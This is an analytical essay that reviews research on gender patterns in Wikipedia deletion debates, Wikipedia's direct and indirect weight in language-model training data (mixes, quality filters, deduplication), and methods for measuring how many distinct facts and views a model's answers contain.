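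Huq and Ciampaglia dealt with this problem by using survival analysis, which let them compare articles of the same age. Medical researchers often use this method to study the time until an event such as death. The data covered 1,975,779 biographies up to November 2023, of which editors had nominated 84,366 for deletion. After adjusting for each article's creation date and whether its subject was alive, Huq and Ciampaglia found that editors nominated women's biographies at a 26% higher rate than men's at any given article age. The difference was larger for people born before 1907, although editors rarely nominated biographies of historical figures of either sex.

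Once a deletion debate began, editors deleted 45.9% of women's biographies and 52.4% of men's, and they took longer to agree on deleting a woman's. Of the biographies they merged or redirected, about 20% of women's went into an article about a man, while fewer than 2% of men's went into an article about a woman. The larger number of men's biographies could not explain this difference. In the pages a model then trains on, those women appear mainly in connection with a man.

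In the same data, editors deleted 9,432 of 390,962 women's biographies after a debate (2.4%) and 31,388 of 1,584,817 men's (2.0%). If they had deleted women's biographies at the men's rate, about 1,700 more would have survived, and women's share of the remaining biographies, which is about 20%, would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Almost all of the gender gap must therefore have other causes. XOR'easter and Bayer cite a 2019 study of sociologists in which Adams and colleagues tentatively concluded that editors were no more likely to delete pages about women, and that the main problem was that women were less likely to have a page in the first place.

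This calculation excludes speedy deletions, declined drafts and articles that volunteers never wrote because they expected them to be deleted. One editor told Tripodi that she mostly writes about dead women because their biographies are less likely to attract notice. The calculation also excludes deleted people who have no entry in Wikidata, the database that Huq and Ciampaglia used to identify biographies. That may partly explain why 43% of their debates left the article in place, compared with 19% in Tripodi's sample, though they also counted debates that ended without agreement as decisions to keep.

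Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023), in *“Too Soon” to Count?*, looked at race as well as sex. They used software that counts mentions in news articles to score the media presence of 843 academics whose biographies editors had nominated for deletion from 2017 to 2020. Among white men, those whose biographies survived had significantly higher scores than those whose biographies did not. The difference was not significant for white women, or for men or women of colour. They concluded that editors apply notability criteria unevenly.

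XOR'easter and Bayer object that editors judge academics by the eight criteria, not by news mentions. The economic historian Sudha Shenoy scored 198, against a median of 12 for white men whose biographies were kept, but editors found few citations to her work. The statistics are also weak. The sample had 419 white men and only 69 women of colour, and the gap between the median scores of kept and deleted biographies was larger among the women of colour than among the white men. A test on so few people can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that media presence made no difference for them. The review defends Wikipedia in its editors' own newspaper, but this objection is correct, and the study is poor evidence of racial bias in either direction.

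### Bias, press coverage or weak articles?

Editors may doubt a woman's notability sooner than a man's. Or the notability test may simply reflect publishers' thinner coverage of women. Women's biographies may also be newer and weaker on average, with fewer references, because beginners write many of them at organised events.

Thin press coverage doesn't explain the outcomes of the deletion debates well. If the nominated women had received less coverage than the nominated men, editors should have deleted more of their biographies, but Tripodi found the opposite, as did Huq and Ciampaglia. Bias could explain the outcomes, because editors who nominate women on weaker grounds will lose more debates. Weak articles could also explain them, because a poor article about a notable woman may attract a nomination and then survive when other editors add sources. Women's biographies may also have better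 defenders, since Tripodi reports that Women in Red volunteers use a bot to alert them when someone nominates an article their network created.

Survival analysis can separate the effect of an article's age from the effect of its subject's sex. However, Huq and Ciampaglia did not adjust for an article's length, its references or its author's experience, so the 26% difference could still partly reflect weaker articles. A better comparison would match men and women on the evidence editors use, such as citations for academics, and include only articles that were equally well sourced when nominated for deletion. An experiment would be cleaner still. Researchers could show experienced editors the same draft under a man's or a woman's name and ask whether they would nominate it. None of these studies ran such an experiment. Bias among editors plausibly explains part of the difference, but nobody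 has isolated its effect.

### The case for deletion

Almost anyone can create a Wikipedia page, so the site attracts hoaxes, advertisements and autobiographies. If no independent source covers a subject, other editors have nothing to check the article against, and an unchecked accusation can seriously harm a living person. Wikipedia's page on deletion and deletionism lists a lack of verifiable sources among the usual reasons for nominating an article for deletion.

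Editors disagree about how much to delete. Deletionists want the encyclopedia to be selective, partly because volunteers must maintain every article and protect it from promotion. Inclusionists would keep most harmless articles, arguing that an online encyclopedia has almost unlimited space and that poor articles often improve with time. In 2007 Jimmy Wales created a very short article about Mzoli's, a South African restaurant, and an editor deleted it 22 minutes later. Others then expanded it, and it stayed. Inclusionists could point to the hasty deletion, while deletionists could reply that the process worked because it led editors to establish that the restaurant was notable.

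The deletionists' concerns apply to training data as well, since removing an article about an invented battle makes the text narrower but more accurate.

### Does deletion remove viewpoints?

None of these studies measured how many deleted articles contained a view that the rest of Wikipedia lacks. Wikipedia's rules suggest the number is small. Its Articles for deletion page describes bias as a fairly weak reason to delete, because editors can often repair a biased article. If only part of a page is at fault, editors should tag or remove only that part, according to Wikipedia's list of policies and guidelines to cite in deletion debates. Most disputes about viewpoint therefore end in ordinary editing, which the deletion tallies don't cover.

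*Who Decides What Stays and Why* (Gao and Ji, 2026) analysed 47,030 deletion debates on Chinese Wikipedia from 2020 to 2024. Notability was the main rationale. The study found no consistent bias for or against users of simplified characters (mostly in mainland China) or traditional characters (mostly in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Script is only a rough guide to a person's politics, so this doesn't rule out bias against particular views. The study also found that very few editors close the debates, which makes the outcomes depend heavily on their judgment.

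Deletion affects the range of views most when a minority theory has its own article, because due weight may have kept the theory out of the main article. Suppose an editor writes an article about the theory that a revolt emptied the abandoned city. If only the theory's inventor has discussed it, the article fails the notability test and editors will probably delete it. If a few other historians have mentioned it, editors may merge the article into the one on the city. Due weight could then limit the theory to a sentence, which would leave out most of the case for it.

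### Deleted articles in training data

The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes snapshots of Wikipedia that developers can use to train models. If an administrator deletes an article in June, the May snapshot contains it and the July snapshot doesn't. Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, deletion also hides all previous versions from the public, so a developer can't recover them from a later snapshot that includes page histories. Passages that editors cut from an article without deleting it remain in those histories, but training only on current text excludes them.

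Any snapshot also includes articles that will later be deleted. If articles deleted after a debate survive for a year on average, then at the January 2024 deletion rate a snapshot contains about 13,500 of them. Deleted text can also reach a model through websites that copy Wikipedia, or through crawls that saved the page before it was deleted. Deletionpedia, a site that is now inactive, collected deleted articles automatically.

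Tripodi told NPR, the US public radio network, that women's absence from Wikipedia carries over into the AI systems that learn from it. This is reasonable, but nobody appears to have measured what these deletions do to a language model. Researchers could test it by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the deleted articles, then asking both about the people those articles covered.

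The average effect would probably be tiny because the debates remove so few articles. It could be larger for the people whose articles are deleted. Editors tend to delete articles whose subjects have little coverage elsewhere, so the deleted page may have been most of what a model could have learned about them. But the experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that a model might not learn much from one short article.

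## How much do reference sources shape training data?

What Wikipedia's editors write or delete can affect a language model only to the extent that Wikipedia influences its training. Some of that influence comes directly from Wikipedia articles in the training text. Wikipedia also influences models indirectly, because other websites copy it and developers have used it as a standard for choosing which web pages to keep in the training data.

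### The direct share

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight when training GPT-3. English Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the roughly 499 billion tokens OpenAI collected, or 0.6%, but made up 3% of the training text, a fivefold increase. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, enough to go through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the ordinary web pages. The share from pages that Reddit users had linked to increased by a slightly larger factor, from 3.8% of the collected text to 22% of the training text. OpenAI accepted a little overfitting, in which a model learns repeated text too closely, in exchange for better training text.

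Other developers also repeated Wikipedia in their training data. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) presents an 825-gibibyte dataset that includes English Wikipedia three times. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's first LLaMA models used Wikipedia in 20 languages, with about two and a half passes over it in the longest training runs. The Allen Institute for AI took a different course with *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), releasing a three-trillion-token corpus that later supplied the encyclopedic text for the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and for Olmo 3.

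| Corpus or model | Year | Wikipedia's share of collected text | Its share of training text | Passes over Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile | 2021 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3 |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 1.7% | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Dolma | 2024 | 0.14% | – | – |
| OLMo 2 | 2025 | – | 0.09% | – |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The shares of collected text are measured by file size for The Pile and LLaMA, and by tokens for the others. The last three rows include Wikibooks, a library of free textbooks. Dolma is a collection without fixed weights, so it has no training share.

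Ettinger and colleagues gave Wikipedia almost no extra weight when training Olmo 3. They used only about two thirds of the Wikipedia text they had collected, and used it once. They repeated only mathematical web pages (about 4.5 passes), program code (3) and scientific papers from one archive (2.4). However, the last three rows of the table all describe one institute's practice, and other developers may still repeat Wikipedia, as the Common Pile's limit of six repetitions allowed.

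Wikipedia's share has fallen because training sets have grown from billions of tokens to trillions, while English Wikipedia has stayed at a few billion. Olmo 3's developers would have had to repeat every article about 48 times to give Wikipedia 3% of the mix, its share in GPT-3. That is close to the fifty copies in the earlier example of the abandoned city, where the summary had a noticeable effect. But the developers avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, and seven passes would have raised Wikipedia's share to only 0.4%.

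Ettinger and colleagues also argue that small, valuable sources are better kept for midtraining, the shorter stage that follows the main part of pretraining. To improve reading comprehension, they used another model to write questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages, and these made up 3% of the 100 billion tokens in that stage. This more than doubled the amount of Wikipedia-based text in Olmo 3's training, to about 0.09% of the total. Quiz questions made from Reddit discussions made up nearly twice as large a share of midtraining.

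The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3's training data dates from March 2023, while the web pages run to the end of 2024. A Wikipedia article that editors deleted between those dates would still be in the data.

### What closed models do not disclose

Outsiders don't know the corresponding figures for the leading commercial models. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the companies behind proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. Anyone could download Llama 2 and Mistral, but their training data wasn't released either.

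*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) proposes inferring what text a model was trained on from its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer from character sequences that are common in some sample of text, so it contains clues about that sample. But the sample may differ from the model's training text. Olmo 3's tokenizer, for instance, is derived from one of OpenAI's. Any figure for Wikipedia's share of a commercial model's training text is therefore a guess unless the developer has published it.

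### Copies on other websites

Many websites republish Wikipedia articles, which could raise its real share above the figures in the table. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web corpus whose developers removed Wikipedia's own pages because they expected to combine the corpus with curated sources. Removing pages by address does not remove copies on other sites.

Deduplication removes most web copies of encyclopedia articles. Ettinger and colleagues started with 38.7 billion web pages and discarded two thirds as exact copies. They then removed near-identical pages, such as an article republished under a different header, and finally cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words), leaving at least one occurrence of each. Because they deduplicated the web pages separately, one web copy of an article could survive alongside the version they added directly.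 Even if that happened to every article, the encyclopedia's share would be only about a tenth of a percent, unless the developers also repeated the surviving copies.

Paraphrases are harder to count. If a travel site rewords a Wikipedia article about a town, deduplication will leave both documents in the training data, even though they have the same origin.

### Filters that use Wikipedia as a standard

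A quality filter can extend Wikipedia's influence to pages that its editors didn't write. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference texts (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) from random web pages by their words, then used its scores to decide which web pages to sample.

Meta's developers trained a filter to recognise pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references, and discarded web pages that didn't resemble them. The pages that passed made up 67% of LLaMA's training text, so Wikipedia's editors indirectly influenced about 15 times as much text as the encyclopedia supplied directly. Their arguments over which newspapers to trust changed which pages articles cite, and could in principle have affected the filter.

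Another method is to train a small language model on Wikipedia and measure how well it predicts each web page. Soldaini and colleagues report that this method put 22% of their pages in the group most like Wikipedia and 50% in the group least like it. They chose not to filter on these scores and instead used simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. They also object to the term "quality filter" because they consider the filtering criteria inherently ideological.

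### Whose pages the filters dropped

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied whose writing GPT-3's filter was likely to exclude. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. On average, articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

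Each of these effects was modest. Suppose one school is in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees, and another is in a fully rural county, in an area where 20% do. Homes near the first school cost four times as much. The regression predicts average scores about 11 points apart on a 100-point scale, and about 7 of those points come from the urban–rural difference. Together, the factors in the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

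An article's subject made a larger difference. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

High scores from the filter did not indicate accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from news outlets with good and bad records of factual accuracy. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction. The filter therefore selected for the subjects and style of its reference texts, but it did not apply anything like Wikipedia's rules on sources.

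Wikipedia supplied only a third of the good examples for this filter, so the filter's effects can't all be attributed to it. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested filters with different reference texts. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used those pages to identify the creators' interests, occupations and locations. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. For the filters that give scores, they checked which sites would remain if a developer kept only the top 10% of pages, and which would be removed if a developer dropped the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to a site's subject, it would keep or drop about 10% of every group.

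| | Filter trained on Wikipedia articles | Filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects most often kept | Research and universities (26%), film (25%) | News media (28%), clubs (23%) |
| Subjects most often dropped | Cleaning and other services (22%), homes (20%) | Blogs (21%), furniture and jewellery (20%) |
| Occupations most often kept | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) |
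| Occupations most often dropped | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |

The filtering method mattered as well as the reference text. A classifier and a small language model, both trained on Wikipedia, produced subject rankings with a correlation of only 0.38. All the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' polished pages, the opposite of what Lucy and colleagues had expected. This counts against the idea that these filters simply remove informal personal writing.

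Reference sources also shape training data less obviously, through the language filters that developers of English corpora use to discard pages in other languages. One widely used filter, fastText's classifier, was trained to recognise languages using Wikipedia, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. Ettinger and colleagues also used a fastText language classifier for Olmo 3. Lucy and colleagues found that such filters gave lower scores to English-language sites from Asia, even after adjusting for subject and length. Some pages contained foreign names that the filters mistook for another language, and others did mix languages.

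These studies measured which pages a filter would drop, not what happens to a model trained on the rest. They also provide little evidence about viewpoints. When a filter drops a wedding planner's page, the model loses some facts about weddings, but probably no position on a disputed question. But a filter that drops most blogs may remove views that established publications don't carry.

### What filters use now

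Several newer English corpora no longer use Wikipedia as the example of good text. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mostly instructions and conversations with chatbots, plus explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 subjects and divided each subject into 20 quality levels, which let them discard the lowest levels and include the best pages up to seven times. They also gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. Web pages made up three quarters of the training text, so these choices probably shaped the mix more than any decision about Wikipedia.

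FineWeb-Edu, another widely used corpus, normally includes only pages that score at least 3 on a 0-to-5 scale of educational value. A small model assigned the scores. It was trained to imitate the grades a much larger language model gave to sample pages, because running the larger model on every page would cost too much.

Wikipedia still has a larger role in some other languages, where clean text is scarcer. *DunbaaBERT* (2026) used Urdu Wikipedia both as training text and as the standard for filtering a noisier collection. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) used Wikipedia, among other datasets, to train three Arabic filters, two of which failed to identify any good documents correctly on one test set. For its multilingual corpus, *FineWeb2* (2025) set limits for each language on features such as average word length. It calculated candidate limits from both Wikipedia and ordinary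 web pages, trained models on the resulting data and kept the limits that worked best.

### Text in an encyclopedic style

A filter can favour encyclopedic writing even if it wasn't trained on Wikipedia. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three educational filters. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two averages rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. Between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages passed the threshold of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or lower. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 subjects the researchers compared.

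The filters may give pages higher scores for their style, or the rewriting may have made some pages better, for example by removing menus and putting facts in a sensible order. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because it didn't include pages rewritten just as clearly in another style. But human graders scored a sample of 100 pages 0.77 points lower on average than a language model did. This suggests that the grades used to train such filters are too generous, at least for this sample, which the researchers drew from the pages whose scores had changed most.

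Some developers put rewritten text directly into training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite Nemotron-CC, a web corpus whose developers paraphrased filtered pages in the style of Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues tested five machine-written parts of that corpus for Olmo 3. They kept one, a set of questions and answers, and rejected the other four because models trained on them did worse than models trained on natural text.

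Rewriting pages in an encyclopedic style doesn't by itself consolidate them. If a model faithfully rewrites 100 pages about the abandoned city one at a time, the result is still 100 documents with five explanations between them. The rewriting could make a minority view sound more authoritative, since a blogger's theory about a revolt would read like an encyclopedia entry. Views would disappear only if the model left them out or changed them to fit what it had learned elsewhere, and the filter scores don't measure how often that happens.

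### Why share is not influence

A source's share of the training text can overstate or understate what a model learns from it. One reason is that repeating text helps less with each pass, though it can keep helping for some time. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models did better after several passes over a small, strictly filtered set of pages than after one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered set, and were still improving after seven passes. The tests measured benchmark performance and how well the models followed instructions, so the smaller set could have narrowed the range of views the models represent without lowering their scores.

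The other reason is that a source may have to pass the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, which they attribute to a model's limited capacity.

Suppose the source makes up a share r of the training text and all its facts are equally common. Each unit of capacity spent on it then reduces the model's error on the source by a constant amount c, which contributes r × c to the overall reduction. A unit spent on web text brings a smaller gain the larger the model is, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If M is the model's capacity and its error on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α), the gain from one more unit is proportional to M^(−α−1), and it counts for the remaining share, 1 − r. The source is worth learning only if

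r / (1 − r) > k × M^(−(α+1)),

where k is a constant that depends on the two kinds of text. The threshold therefore falls quickly as models grow. If α were 0.3, for example, a model with ten times the capacity would have a threshold about 20 times lower.

Gu and colleagues found the predicted relationship between the threshold and model size for both invented biographies and real facts from Wikipedia. They also found sharp thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Extra training was a poor substitute for a larger share of the training data, because the training needed to reach a given accuracy eventually grew faster than exponentially as they reduced the biographies' share.

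By this reasoning, a 0.04% share could be enough for a very large model and useless for a small one. The experiments can't show how large a model would have to be for Wikipedia's share to be enough, because the biographies consisted of random facts that appeared nowhere else. Other web pages repeat much of what Wikipedia contains, so a model can learn the date of a famous battle without training on the encyclopedia.

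A reference source can also be a small share of the training data overall but a large share of the text on a particular subject. If a village has one Wikipedia article and two other web pages of similar length, Wikipedia supplies a third of the text about it. But the model may not retain much from so little text. It learns far more about a famous subject, but the Wikipedia article is then one document among thousands. An encyclopedia probably has the most influence on subjects between these extremes, where its article is a large part of the text and other pages repeat its account often enough for the model to learn it.

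### Evidence that Wikipedia is nothing special

Developers originally gave Wikipedia extra weight because they considered it good text, without having shown that it produced better models. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested data mixes more systematically, training 512 models of a million parameters each on different mixes of 17 parts of The Pile and using the results to predict how well other mixes would work. The predicted ranking of 64 mixes almost perfectly matched their actual ranking in models a thousand times larger. General web text had a stronger positive correlation with performance across the benchmarks than Wikipedia did.

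This is good evidence that a developer who cares about those benchmarks doesn't need to favour Wikipedia. It is weaker evidence about facts and viewpoints, because most of the benchmarks test common sense, logic or reading comprehension, and none measures the range of views in a model's answers. The method for choosing mixes also kept small sources from getting very large weights, so Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when Wikipedia dominates the mix.

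Gu and colleagues also warn that a tiny model may be below the threshold for learning from a fact-rich source even when a large model is above it, so experiments on small models could make the source look worthless. Ettinger and colleagues may have undervalued the encyclopedia for the same reason, because they chose Olmo 3's data mix partly by training models with 30 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model.

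## How is the range of views measured, and how wide should it be?

The benchmarks that developers use to choose a data mix don't measure the range of facts or views in a model's answers, so researchers need other methods. These methods can give opposite results for the same answers, and none of them determines how wide the range should be.

### Counting distinct claims

The method that Wright and colleagues developed for factual diversity has four steps:

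1. Ask the model about a topic in many ways. They used 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, because one prompt shows only how the model responds to that wording.
2. Split the answers into single claims. Another language model did this, three sentences at a time.
3. Group equivalent claims. Two claims belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. A small model trained to recognise entailment compared each claim with the six most similar ones.
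4. Calculate diversity from the share of claims in each group.

For viewpoint diversity, a researcher can instead group the answers by the position they take.

The third step is the hardest. When Wright and colleagues checked a sample of the groups, the claims in each group mostly shared a meaning (scoring 4.17 on a five-point scale), but about 14% of the ungrouped claims belonged in a group. Such errors make a model look more diverse than it is, because they count one claim as two. Grouping claims by general similarity reduced that error to 0.4% but lowered the score for shared meaning to 3.48, because it put different claims together. The absolute numbers are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models measured in the same way.

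The method also counts false claims the same as true ones, so a model that produced a new, false date for every battle would score very well.

### The effective number of views

Wright and colleagues summarise the shares with Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of one claim or view, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a model's answers split among four views with shares of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The terms −p ln p are about 0.18, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.71, and exp(0.71) is about 2.0. The model is about as diverse as one that gives two views equally often. If each view had a share of 0.25, the result would be exactly 4.

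A simple count would give 4 in both cases and so ignore how rare three of the views are. Entropy, the sum before taking the exponential, reflects rarity but is hard to interpret. The exponential of entropy doubles when two equally large and equally diverse sets of answers with no views in common are combined, so it makes sense to call one model's answers twice as diverse as another's.

The effective number does not show how common each view is, however. A value of 2.0 can come from two equally common views or from one dominant view and three rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also report the share of the most common idea. They collected 750 answers from 15 models asked for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was still 6.2, largely because 132 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave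 only one, it was 1.9. Both figures are correct, but only the 6.2 includes variety within single answers.

### Why samples need equal coverage

Drawing the same number of claims from every model understates how much the models differ in diversity. Suppose model A has 20 equally likely claims to make about a topic and model B has 200. In 50 draws, A produces about 18 distinct claims and B about 44. The sample covers nearly all of A's claims but less than a quarter of B's, so B looks less than two and a half times as diverse as A, although the true ratio is ten.

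Sample coverage measures how complete a sample is. It is the probability that the model's next claim will be one that has already come up, which in this example is about 92% for A and 22% for B. Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate coverage from the rare claims in the sample:

V = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In this formula, n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. If a sample of 100 claims has 30 groups with one claim and 10 with two, coverage is about 70%. If it has five of each, coverage is about 95%.

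The remedy is to discard claims at random from the more complete samples until all have the same coverage. In the example, this cuts A's sample from 50 claims to about five, which contain 4.5 distinct claims on average. B's 44 distinct claims are then about ten times as many, which is the correct ratio. Wright and colleagues cut their models' samples on each topic to the lowest coverage that any model reached on it.

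### Similarity scores

Splitting answers into claims and grouping the claims takes a lot of computing, so many studies compare whole answers instead. An embedding model converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones.

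Sentence similarity scores distinguish topics better than positions. Wright and colleagues compared a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory with two altered versions. Its similarity to the negated version was 0.94, higher than the 0.81 for a version that replaced "information theory" with "quantum theory".

The Vendi score combines the similarities between answers into an effective number. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) put the similarity between every pair of n answers into a table and divide the table by n. They then calculate its eigenvalues, which describe how far the answers spread in independent directions, and apply the Hill-Shannon formula to those eigenvalues instead of to shares. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill-Shannon diversity requires known shares and treats all views as equally different. The Vendi score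 needs no categories and allows for degrees of similarity. The two measures agree if answers with the same view have a similarity of 1 and all others 0.

With real embeddings they can disagree badly. Suppose that answers to one prompt have a similarity of 0.7 if they express different views in fixed wording, and 0.8 if they express one view in different wording. For 100 answers, the scores are:

| Answers | Effective number of views | Vendi score |
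|---|---|---|
| Four equally common views, each always in the same words | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Four views with shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, each always in the same words | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| One view in 100 different wordings | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Four views score as two because they share a topic, while a single view scores as four when its wording varies. Real answers vary in both wording and view, so these errors partly offset each other, but nobody can tell from the score alone by how much.

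Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one respect, such as the number of topics, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The most widely used measure, the average distance between pairs of texts, did worse than several others, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score did better (an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct ranking), and a measure based on a network of the texts did best (0.88). Some results changed with the embedding model. Because the test used topics as its categories, a measure that passed might still fail to separate arguments for prisons from arguments against them.

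*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) addresses this weakness with a score based on entailment. A classifier compares every pair of replies in a conversation, and the score adds 1 if one reply contradicts the other, subtracts 1 if one entails the other, and adds 0 otherwise. The paper tested the score on replies by people who had been told to vary their wording but keep the meaning either similar (such as "Sorry, but I don't agree" and "I think you are wrong about that") or different. A version weighted by the classifier's confidence had a correlation of 0.62 with these instructions, almost as high as human raters' 0.63. The best embedding measure reached 0.59, which was not significantly worse than the weighted score, while a measure of distinct word sequences reached 0.34.

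Contradiction is too strict a test for many disputes. Drought and an epidemic could both have helped to empty the abandoned city, so the score would count two answers blaming different causes as neutral, although historians would see two explanations. Contradictions can also be a sign of incoherence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that one post-trained version of Olmo 3 often contradicted itself across samples on contested subjects, but could not determine whether this reflected multiple views or incoherence. On a story-writing task, the same version used more varied wording than the base model (0.80 against 0.23 on a scale of distinct word sequences), but its stories' embeddings were closer together (an average distance of 0.20 against 0.54). A researcher could therefore report a large gain or a large loss in diversity from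 the same stories, depending on the measure.

### Comparing like with like

Similarity scores also need a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between model answers to unrelated prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Almost any two metaphors about time will look worryingly similar if the baseline is unrelated answers, and this is part of the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*.

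The best matched baseline is usually an equal number of human answers to the same prompt, processed in the same way. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) used two sets of human answers in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They used embeddings to draw a small region around each answer in the first set, then counted how many regions contained at least one model answer. They repeated the count with the second human set in place of the model's answers.

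The second human set reached about 89% of the first, so answers as varied as people's should score about 89%, not 100%. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters averaged 35% on unusual uses for everyday objects, 39% on lists of unrelated words, and 47% on Harry Potter fan fiction. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 more than doubled the scores on the first two tasks. The models fell furthest behind on unusual human answers. These tasks test creativity in small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about political or historical views in the largest ones, but the same design would work for those too.

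Good human baselines are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants and discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

A crowd is also not always the right comparison, because one person who answered the same question 50 times would repeat themselves too. If the concern is that a model will replace many different writers, its answers should be compared with the writers' combined output. If it replaces one reference librarian, a fairer test is whether a single answer covers as much as the librarian's would.

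### Opinion surveys

Existing surveys provide a human baseline for viewpoints. A researcher gives a model a survey's multiple-choice questions, estimates how often it chooses each option, and compares these shares with the respondents' shares. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used this method and, according to Yang and colleagues, found substantial discrepancies between the models' answers and the opinions of different demographic groups. Yang and colleagues also cite Meister and colleagues (2025), who found that models were generally better at stating how a population's opinions divide than at reproducing that division across repeated answers. A model may therefore contain information about minority opinions that its own answers don't reflect.

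A model can match the views of a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equally large groups. In one, 80% choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that reverses the groups' opinions still matches the population's even split, although it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Dividing people into smaller groups helps expose such errors, but the estimates become less certain because each group has fewer respondents.

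Matching survey results may also be a poor aim for a model that answers one person at a time. If 20% of the public holds a view and the model gives that view in 20% of its answers, most users will never see it, and the rest may see only that view.

### Covering every reasonable position

The alternative is to count the positions a single answer represents. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated how well answers from eight language models represented their own view. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. A model's OvertonScore is the average share of views it covers.

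For example, people held six views on gun control. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed the constitutional right to own guns. An answer that covered only these two views would score 2/6, or 0.33, but it would score 0.66 if each view were weighted by its share of supporters.

The eight models, released in 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have scored 0.17. Using the best of the eight models' answers for each view raised the score to only 0.69, so the models tended to miss some of the same views. On the weighted score, most models did worse than a hypothetical answer that represented only the largest group.

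The scores depend on whether people felt well represented, so they don't mean that the models failed to mention 60% of the views. People who share an opinion can disagree about whether an answer represents it well, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this made the largest groups harder to satisfy. The sample was also American, so a view common in India but rare in the United States might not form a group.

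Models that covered more views, as measured by OvertonScore, tended to give answers that people in an earlier study found more politically slanted. The correlation (−0.41) could easily be chance, because the two studies had only seven models and 15 questions in common. Coverage and neutrality are different in any case, since a bland answer that takes no side may represent nobody.

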